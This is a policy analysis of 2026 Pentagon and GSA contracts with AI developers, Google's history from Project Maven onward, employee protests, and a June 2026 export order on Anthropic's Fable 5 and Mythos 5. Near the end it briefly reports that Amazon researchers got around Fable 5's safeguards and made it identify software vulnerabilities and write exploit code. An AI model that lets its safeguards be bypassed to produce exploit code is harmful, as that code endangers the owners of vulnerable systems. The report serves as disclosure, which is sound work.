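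| Microsoft | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | None published | Not published | None reported | Pentagon announcement, press reports |
| Amazon | May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | None published | Not published | None reported | Pentagon announcement, press reports |

Most of what is known about Google's terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on one unnamed source. Reuters could not verify the terms, according to The Jerusalem Post, but *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" part. The reported exclusion is weakly worded, since a binding ban would normally say "shall not". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The agreement also denies Google any right to veto lawful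 operational decisions.

The Pentagon said Microsoft and Amazon agreed to "any lawful use", the Miami Herald reported. But both had worked with the military on classified systems for years, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) found it unclear whether the new agreements changed much. Newsmax also reported that one unnamed company's agreement calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission, so a company may have exclusions in its agreement even if it hasn't published any.

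Nvidia and Reflection have less control over safeguards because they work on open models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The Pentagon could remove restrictions from its own copy of an open model.

### What OpenAI signed and then changed

OpenAI has published more of its terms than its rivals have. The day after signing, it released *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes the main clauses and lists three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

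The clauses are narrower than the red lines. They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The original surveillance wording barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment and the laws, orders and directives on intelligence work.

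OpenAI relies heavily on how it delivers the model, which runs only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI also controls the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around the model, and says it can use them to check that nobody crosses its red lines. Employees with security clearances work with the military's users. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

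The contract papers partly support this account. The February 27 version provides for OpenAI engineers at combatant commands and has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google contract papers it had received. But it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so OpenAI's contract may not be unusual in having one.

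OpenAI had to change the surveillance clause within days. Critics feared that the Pentagon could lawfully use AI to analyze Americans' data on a huge scale, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", as TechRadar reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the problem with Michael. On March 2 the company announced a new clause, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also prohibits deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources.

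The two sides had not formally signed this wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on it the next day. In May, according to Newsmax, OpenAI said its agreement was still the one it had announced in early March, which suggests that the change was kept.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but that promise does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled messages that week raised more questions about how far it would go for the government.

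### Following the law and accepting a ban

The law binds the Pentagon whether or not a contract mentions it, so a promise to follow the law adds little, except perhaps a right to end the contract if the government breaks that promise. But a separate ban in the contract forbids something that would otherwise be legal.

Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million phones and asks a model to find everyone who attended a protest. If the contract just requires the agency to follow the law, the developer can object only if the search is illegal. But the search would break a contract that bans tracking Americans with purchased data, even if it is legal.

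A ban can also last longer than a promise to follow the rules, which normally loosens when Congress or the Pentagon loosens a rule. OpenAI says its contract avoids this because it refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". Tillipman answers that the public can't judge how this works without the full agreement. Even if the text of a law stays fixed, the government may later interpret it differently.

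OpenAI's revised surveillance clause combines the two approaches. It specifically covers purchased data, as a ban would, but it begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the interpretation to the Pentagon. She also worries about the word "intentionally". An analyst investigating a foreign agent might get detailed information about Americans as a by-product, and the Pentagon could say it hadn't intended any domestic surveillance.

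The weapons clause is still mostly a promise to follow law and policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren points out that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The clause therefore requires human control only where law or policy does.

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the cloud-only deployment doesn't allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to work without a connection. But a model in a data center could presumably choose targets for a weapon that other software steers.

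### Permission, government versions and the model everyone uses

A developer can permit more uses of an existing model, build a government version that refuses less, or change the model it sells to everyone. The evidence is strong that developers have permitted more uses. All five companies in the table did so, according to the companies themselves, the Pentagon or press reports.

Anthropic launched Claude Gov in June 2025, before the dispute, and said the models refuse less when they work with classified material. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's original contract had no "all lawful use" clause, and such clauses are unusual in defense contracts. Anthropic was therefore willing to loosen the model's behavior for the military while keeping its limits on surveillance and weapons. OpenAI criticized this general approach in February, claiming that other developers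 had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies.

The Pentagon wanted something similar from OpenAI. One contract document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had requested only final contracts. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this document was one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says no active OpenAI contract contains the phrase. The February 27 version still has a heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text under it. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for this wording, but not that OpenAI accepted it.

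Google is reportedly required to help adjust its safety settings and filters, which is closer to this kind of concession. The Pentagon could ask for fewer refusals after signing the contract, although the reports don't say whether Google must make every change it requests.

A government edition doesn't necessarily refuse less. On August 31, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok to its GenAI.mil portal, which already offered Gemini for Government (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience" for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. It may differ from the ordinary product mainly in security.

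None of these agreements is known to have changed a model sold to everyone. In September, The Intercept reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Developers have reason to keep the products separate, because a government version takes some engineering work, but a looser general model could upset millions of private customers, making C, the cost of complying, much higher.

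### Rules for every purchase

Besides addressing contract wording, Hegseth's January 2026 memo told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this instruction covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

If so, it conflicts with OpenAI's control of its safety stack. Suppose OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. The contract permits the use but also lets OpenAI run the filters, and the published clauses don't settle which term prevails. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

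A separate rule on political bias seems more likely to affect the models that private customers use. Trump issued an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025, and on December 11 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply it. Language models that agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Agencies must include these requirements in new solicitations. Before extending an existing contract, they must also add the requirements to it where practicable.

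A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract for default, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The budget office exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible.

On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates for these rules. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials can also ask how the developer trained and tested a model and what filters it uses. They may adapt the templates' wording to each purchase. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

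A developer could meet the neutrality rules by retraining its general model, or by giving the government's copy different standing instructions. The rules mostly require disclosure and a complaints process, and there's no public evidence that they led any developer to retrain. Retraining caused by the rules would be hard to identify, because developers also have commercial reasons to avoid models that seem partisan.

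GSA tried to go as far as the Pentagon with its draft AI clause of March 6, 2026. Tillipman wrote that the clause would have extended the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases and stopped models from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reported that the draft didn't mention suppliers' standard commercial terms, which GSA's schedule contracts usually include. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) warned contractors of "substantial and wide-ranging obligations".

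Industry objected strongly to GSA's proposed AI clause. On March 19, GSA extended the comment period and dropped the clause from its next update of schedule contracts. The Coalition for Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts, submitted one of the responses, *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

On June 17, GSA published a narrower draft covering only large language models that process government data. The law firm PilieroMazza said the draft responded to complaints about scope and feasibility but gave the contractors it still covered more detailed duties. The changes included protection for trade secrets and a chance for contractors to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The same association, now called the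 Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, sent more comments in August (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists its main requirements, which cover data, subcontractors, intellectual property, notice of model changes and plans for leaving a supplier. The list does not include an "any lawful use" term or a ban on refusals, which suggests GSA dropped or softened those demands. The rules on moving data could still make it easier for agencies to change suppliers.

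GSA may have retreated because its draft affected so many suppliers at once. They shared an interest in resisting it, and none could gain an advantage by accepting it early. The Pentagon negotiated with developers separately, so each had to consider whether a rival had already agreed.

### Why the rivals agreed

OpenAI's timing suggests that it wanted the business Anthropic was losing. It negotiated the deal in a few days and announced it within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Altman later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

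OpenAI and xAI had started to expand their military work before Anthropic lost its place. OpenAI had agreed to expand its Pentagon contract on February 6, three weeks earlier, according to a document The Intercept obtained. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard by February 23. The Pentagon was already threatening Anthropic by then, so xAI may have seen an opening.

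Kahn reported that OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. A company that only wanted to replace Anthropic probably wouldn't have asked for that, although OpenAI lost nothing by asking.

The other explanation is that these companies gave up little by accepting the terms. OpenAI stopped banning "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google dropped a similar pledge in 2025, before Hegseth issued his memo. xAI bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, while OpenAI limited its part to translating voice commands, according to Axios. Microsoft and Amazon already did classified work. Accepting the terms probably required little of xAI and the two cloud companies, so their agreement is weak evidence of government leverage.

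OpenAI and Google are better tests of government leverage because they claim to share Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both apparently got a weaker form of those limits in writing, which made it easier for them to agree. Tom's Hardware reported that Google also turned down some military work, leaving a $100 million drone-swarm program.

Before Google signed, it had seen what happened to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Google could argue that rivals had accepted similar terms and that refusing would carry significant legal and business risks. Each new agreement gave the Pentagon another option, so the next developer had less bargaining power. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Warren cited a report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

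The Pentagon had to compromise too. By OpenAI's account, it gave up the "minimal refusal rates" wording and reopened the surveillance clause within days, after OpenAI's staff and users objected. It had just excluded the only frontier developer on its classified networks, so it had strong reason to keep OpenAI.

xAI, Microsoft and Amazon probably agreed mainly because they had little to lose by doing so. Google's decision is better evidence of government pressure, because it reportedly gave up more control over its safeguards than OpenAI did and signed after the government had punished Anthropic. But Google had already been moving back into defense work, and it might have accepted similar terms without that pressure.

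### Who should set the limits

Tillipman objects to "regulation by contract", in which the government and individual suppliers settle questions about surveillance and weapons that should be matters of public law. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it in private, whereas a law applies generally and Congress debates it in public. In March 2026, the public learned about new limits on military surveillance from Altman's social media posts.

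A developer that ends its contract over a forbidden use also can't undo that use. Tillipman thinks technical controls such as OpenAI's could work better because they can block a use immediately. But they last only as long as the government tolerates them.

The Pentagon answers, as it did to Anthropic, that elected leaders should set the limits on lawful use. Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's position was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. An operation that used several models would also be hard to run if each supplier had its own rules.

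Some people outside the Pentagon share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies had the power to decide matters in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". In July OpenAI said companies' role was "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

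The Boeing comparison is imperfect because an AI developer has to decide what its model will refuse, even if that is almost nothing, and Boeing makes no such decision about its airplanes. The developer can't leave every decision about refusals to the customer, though it can make a version that follows the customer's choices more closely.

Tillipman and Hegseth both doubt that suppliers should write the rules for war, but they disagree about whether "any lawful use" is an adequate rule when the law has gaps. Warren says the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons. Where the law has no rule or is unclear, the Pentagon decides how it may use the models it buys.

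In late April 2026, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, although committees planned to take up the annual defense bill that summer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to give people time to think before they approve an AI weapon's action. If Congress passed such a rule, it would apply no matter which developer's model the Pentagon used, so no developer would have to risk its contract by asking for it.

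## When employees push a company out of defense work

In 2018, a staff protest led Google to give up a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. In April 2026, Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon even though hundreds of its employees had asked it not to. Frontier developers depend on researchers who can easily find other jobs, so taking a contract that staff oppose can mean losing some of those researchers as well as doing the work.

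This loss is part of C, the cost of complying, so staff who object can offset some of the government's leverage.

### What a departure costs

The staff part of C is roughly

staff cost = N × d × v

- N is the number of employees the company would struggle to replace.
- d is the added chance that each of them leaves because of the contract.
- v is the cost of losing one, including the delay to the company's models.

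Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 employees, that 2% of them would quit over a defense contract, and that each departure would cost the company $10 million. It would lose 20 people at a cost of $200 million, which equals the most a July 2025 Pentagon award could pay and would far exceed the profit on it. If only 0.2% quit, the cost would fall to $20 million.

For a few people, v may be far higher. In 2024, Google rehired two former researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, through a deal with the startup Character.ai, reportedly paying $2.7 billion to license its technology (Fortune, 2026). Some of that money was for the technology itself, so the figure overstates what the two men were worth to Google. Shazeer left again in 2026, with no reported connection to military work.

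Managers can't observe d before they sign a contract. They can learn a little from a petition, but an employee gives up much less by signing one than by resigning. A resignation can also mislead them, because the person may have been about to leave anyway. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who quit over the 2026 deal, thought he would have stayed a few more months if Google had refused it, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. By that estimate, the deal lost Google only a few months of his work.

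### Google's work on Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyze drone video with AI. Its first leader, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to work with one of Google's research groups, DeepMind or Google Brain, but made no headway with either. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work instead, as the journalist Katrina Manson explained in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

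Google's software labeled buildings and other objects in the footage to help Air Force analysts find targets, according to The Intercept (2019). Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, insisted that it was "not a weapons project". Many Google engineers feared that the military would use their work to choose whom to kill.

Google signed on to Maven in September 2017 through a contractor called ECS Federal. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Google would get $15 million over 18 months and that its sales staff expected the program's budget to grow to $250 million a year. The staff also linked Maven to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, which one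 sales executive called "priceless".

Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff the contract was worth only $9 million. Even the higher figure of $15 million over 18 months was less than 0.01% of Alphabet's revenue. R, the direct loss from giving up the contract, was therefore tiny, and Google was mainly interested in the larger contracts that might follow.

In the leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, warned early on that the media would treat the contract as "red meat" and that it could damage the company's image. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew colleagues' attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. The public learned of Google's role in March 2018. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google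 to cancel the contract and stay out of "the business of war", and that at least a dozen resigned.

On June 1, Greene told her division that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019 and not sign another. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that it would not choose to pursue Maven again, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Her remarks are good evidence that the protest caused the decision, although bad publicity outside the company probably contributed.

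A week later, Google published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and uses that break international law or human rights. Chief executive Sundar Pichai called them "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, according to Fortune (2018). But the principles still allowed military work, and Google kept supplying Maven until the contract ended.

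### Why Google did not bid for JEDI

In October 2018, Google said it would not compete for the JEDI contract because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have, Firstpost reported. Google had provisional approval to handle government data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances.

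Tech Inquiry, a group that studies government technology contracts, thinks the certification problem mattered more. Amazon or Microsoft was almost certain to win, so Google could avoid an embarrassing defeat by withdrawing. Google also said it would have supported portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed joint bids, which suggests it didn't object to much of the work.

The lack of certification is an example of procurement burden, the time and money a company must spend to meet the government's rules before it can sell anything. A company that withdraws for this reason might bid if the government paid for the approvals or sped them up, but that wouldn't satisfy an employee who objects to the work itself. Google gave both reasons for withdrawing from JEDI, so JEDI is much weaker evidence of employee power than Maven is.

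The Pentagon awarded its JEDI cloud contract to Microsoft in 2019 and canceled it in 2021. Google then won a place on the replacement contract, which it shares with three rivals.

### Who took over Maven and whether it slowed

Google's exit worried the Pentagon. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had started Maven, said he was "alarmed", according to Engadget (2018). Current and former officials told Tadjdeh, in *Google Versus The Pentagon*, that the effects could be disastrous.

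Several companies took over parts of the work. An unnamed company inherited Google's contract and ran some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, so Google remained indirectly connected to the program. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft received about $30 million in subcontracts from 2019 and Amazon about $20 million from 2020. Those subcontracts don't mention Maven, but Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* explains that the researcher Jack Poulson linked them to it through other ECS Federal agreements.

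Cukor also asked Palantir to build a display combining the military's intelligence feeds. Palantir and several competitors developed test versions over about six months, and Palantir's became the Maven Smart System, the platform that later ran Claude. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson doubts that Palantir simply "took over" from Google, because public records don't show how much work Amazon and Microsoft continued to do.

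Google's departure doesn't seem to have slowed Maven much. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the program, calls the departure a major setback but reports that Maven's use grew to more than 60 sites in 2018. The Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with another company maintaining them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. By then the Pentagon had other suppliers, and an Army corps began testing Palantir's platform for targeting that year.

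One Maven team member claims that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the use of AI on military drone feeds. Nobody can test this claim. Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, so it is far from clear that Google's continued work would have prevented the strike.

The protest changed how the Pentagon dealt with technology companies. The Pentagon gave its new Joint AI Center an initial focus on humanitarian missions, partly to ease engineers' opposition, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*. Shanahan concluded that the Pentagon and Google should have been more open about the project. He told a 2019 conference that he was glad the dispute had come before a crisis, FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven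 was a ‘little bit of a canary’* reported.

### Earlier exits from defense work

Technology companies had left defense work before, often for reasons that had little to do with their staff. In 1990, Honeywell spun off its munitions and torpedo business as a new company, Alliant Techsystems, after trying to sell it and failing to find a suitable buyer. The spin-off can look like a victory for conscience because activists in Minneapolis had protested against Honeywell's cluster bombs for two decades, but Honeywell left only part of the defense market and kept making electronics for military aircraft.

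IBM sold its federal systems unit to the defense company Loral in 1994 for about $1.5 billion. IBM had lost roughly $8 billion the year before, and its new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, was selling assets to raise cash. Defense budgets were also shrinking after the Cold War. Higher prices from the government might keep a company with these problems in defense work, but they would do little to persuade engineers who don't want to build weapons.

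Google's withdrawal of Schaft is harder to classify. Google bought the Japanese robot maker in 2013, shortly before Schaft's machine won the first round of a disaster-response contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA said Schaft left the contest in 2014 to work on its first commercial product. Google had already said that it didn't plan to become a military contractor, so it may also have disliked the connection with the Pentagon. There is no good evidence that employees forced the decision.

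Maven is the only one of these cases in which employees clearly made a company give up defense work it would otherwise have kept. Even then, Google gave up only one small contract, and its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, later called the withdrawal "a decision focused on a discrete contract".

### When staff protested and the company stayed

In late 2018, Microsoft won a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for US soldiers. In February 2019, a group of employees asked it to cancel the contract, saying that they hadn't signed up to develop weapons. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, arguing that the company should not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedom.

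Microsoft's Army contract was worth about 32 times Google's $15 million Maven contract, and the Army followed it in 2021 with a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. A few hundred employees signed the Microsoft letter, compared with more than 4,000 at Google. Microsoft therefore had more revenue at stake and probably less to lose from staff opposition, and both made it easier for the company to stay.

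Later protests at Google also failed. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations, according to TIME. They made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff, similar to the share of Google employees who signed the Maven letter. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google took no decisive action.

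Protesting had also become riskier. In April 2024, Google fired more than two dozen workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. An engineer who handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices has since claimed that Google unfairly dismissed him (Booth, 2026, *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him*). If employees fear for their jobs, fewer will sign a letter, and managers will find it harder to tell how many are thinking of leaving.

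### Google's return to military AI

Google began repairing its relationship with the Pentagon almost at once. In November 2019, Walker said the company was "eager to do more" and was already working with the Joint AI Center on cybersecurity, health care and business automation, according to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019). Google was also seeking more security certifications, after missing out on JEDI partly because it lacked them.

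Google's return to defense work was slow at first. In an early count, *Google received another half million from the Pentagon to process aerial imagery*, Poulson found only about $2.89 million in unclassified orders for Google under the shared cloud contract. Its classified work could have been worth more.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. Employees lost a written promise they could hold the company to. Some objected, but Google didn't restore it. Five months after the change, the company won its Pentagon award of up to $200 million.

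Manson thinks the war in Ukraine was one turning point, because it persuaded people inside the Pentagon that Maven was useful. She also found that many companies let staff who disliked government work move to another part of the business. This lowers d, since an employee who objects can avoid the work without resigning. Moving is less helpful to someone who works on Gemini itself, because the Pentagon and private customers use versions of the same model.

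### The letters and resignations of 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon set off new protests at both Google and OpenAI.

| Date | Who signed | Signatures | What they asked for | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google AI staff, writing to chief scientist Jeff Dean | More than 100 | Anthropic's two limits, for Gemini | Google signed in April with weaker wording |
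| From February | Google and OpenAI staff, in a public letter | About 225 at first, later nearly 1,000 | Refusal of mass surveillance and autonomous killing | OpenAI signed, then revised its surveillance clause; Google signed |
| April | Google staff, writing to Pichai | More than 580, later about 1,000 | No classified military work | Google signed |

The Decoder gives the early figures for the two February letters, citing the New York Times for the letter to Dean. The later total for the public letter comes from TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Nearly 100 of the public letter's signers worked at OpenAI, according to an Atlantic report relayed by Hvylya. Google and OpenAI employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

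Employee protest at OpenAI may have improved the surveillance clause in the company's defense contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal, according to Fortune (2026). But customers were objecting at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to staff.

Google made no public concession after the April letter. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that more than 20 of the signers were directors or vice presidents. The signers argued that Google can't monitor how the military uses its models on networks cut off from the internet. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* reports that they warned of "irreparable damage" to the company's reputation. Management told staff that Google "proudly"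 works with the military.

In May, DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionize. They asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Fortune (2026). The campaign also planned research strikes, in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. A strike could hurt Google more than a few resignations would, because many people could stop work at once without giving up their jobs.

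The resignations continued after the deal. Turner left in June and described his attempts to stop the contract in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). In October, AI researcher Andreas Kirsch and research engineer Sofia Liguori also left over military work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Liguori said that colleagues were afraid to speak out. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, NDTV's *'Ashamed To Work': Google DeepMind Employees Resign Over Pentagon AI Contracts* reported.

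Jeff Dean's departure in August would have been a far greater loss, and Pichai tried to keep him. Turner welcomed it as fulfilling a pledge Dean made in 2018, but acknowledged that no public information links it to the Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) describes DeepMind as suffering from delayed models, the loss of prominent researchers, and the dispute over defense contracts. Because employees have so many reasons to leave, counting every departure as a protest would greatly exaggerate d.

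### Whether employees have lost power

Measured by signatures, protest at Google was much smaller in 2026 than it was over Maven. More than 4,000 people signed the Maven letter, equal to nearly 5% of Alphabet's workforce of about 85,000 at the time. About 600 signed the April 2026 letter before the deal became public, equal to 0.3% of a workforce of nearly 195,000. The total later reached about 1,000, or 0.5%.

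These shares may understate how many employees objected. A DeepMind researcher said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that many staff didn't know about the deal because Google never clearly announced it internally. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said in the same article that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. She added that layoffs have made tech workers easier to replace and that companies hope AI will do more of the engineering.

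Those changes affect ordinary engineers more than the few researchers rivals want to hire. But a researcher who objects to military work now has fewer places to work. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted the Pentagon's terms, and even Anthropic objected to only two uses. Someone who refuses all military work might have to leave frontier development.

The cost of refusing has also risen. In 2018, Google could give up a $15 million contract without facing an exclusion order. By 2026, it had to consider the risk of being treated like Anthropic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protest adds $100 million to C. That would outweigh the loss of a contract worth $10 million in profit, but not a 5% chance of losing $10 billion, which has an expected cost of $500 million. Employees could therefore fail to change the company's decision even if they could hurt it as much as they could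 in 2018.

Both explanations probably apply to Google. The drop in signatures suggests that defense work carried less risk of losing staff, while the government's treatment of Anthropic made refusing such work look riskier. Three named researchers had publicly left DeepMind over military work by the end of October, whereas at least a dozen employees had left Google over Maven. At the invented value of $10 million each, the three departures cost $30 million, too little to outweigh even a modest risk of exclusion.

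Employees may have more influence over a contract's wording than over whether the company signs it. OpenAI could revise its surveillance clause without losing the Pentagon's business, so even minor trouble with staff could justify the change. Google's researchers asked the company to refuse all classified work, which would have been much more expensive. By May, the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune hoped only that staff could use "the little leverage that exists" to make Google more open about its military contracts.

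## How much of the pressure comes from powers other than buying

When Google weighed its researchers' objections against the risk of exclusion, the Pentagon was both a customer and part of a state. A developer may give way to a government because it wants the business or because it fears an order, an investigation or a prosecution, and only the first motive reflects purchasing leverage.

One way to separate purchasing leverage from coercive public power is to imagine a private company, such as an insurer, spending the same amount as the agency and making the same demand. Any pressure the insurer could also apply is purchasing leverage, and the rest is coercive public power.

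| Measure | Could a private buyer of the same size do it? |
|---|---|
| Let a contract lapse | Yes |
| Stop its contractors from using a model in their work for it | Yes, if the contractors need its business |
| Formally declare a supplier a national security risk | No |
| Stop a developer from giving foreigners access to a model | No |
| Force a developer to accept an order | No |
| Demand documents in an official investigation | No |

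The inequality from earlier can include both kinds of pressure. A developer complies when

C < p × (R + S + X) + r × L

- r is the added chance that refusing leads the state to use a coercive power.
- L is what that would cost the developer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a demand would cost a developer $0.4 billion and that the customer's threat to stop buying has an expected cost of $0.15 billion. The developer would refuse an insurer, which can stop buying but can't issue orders. If refusing a government also adds a 5% chance of an order that costs $10 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises to $0.65 billion and the developer complies. The possible order accounts for $0.5 billion of that, so more than three-quarters of the pressure comes from powers other than buying.

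The variable r measures only how much the developer's decision about the contract raises the chance of an order. If the state would issue the order whatever the developer decided, r is zero and the order gives the government no extra say over contract terms.

### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a license to transfer either model to any other country or to any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

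The order also covered "deemed exports", which happen when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its older models stayed available.

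The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A report from Amazon apparently prompted the directive. Amazon's researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Anthropic said every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

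On June 26, Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after an interruption of just under three weeks.

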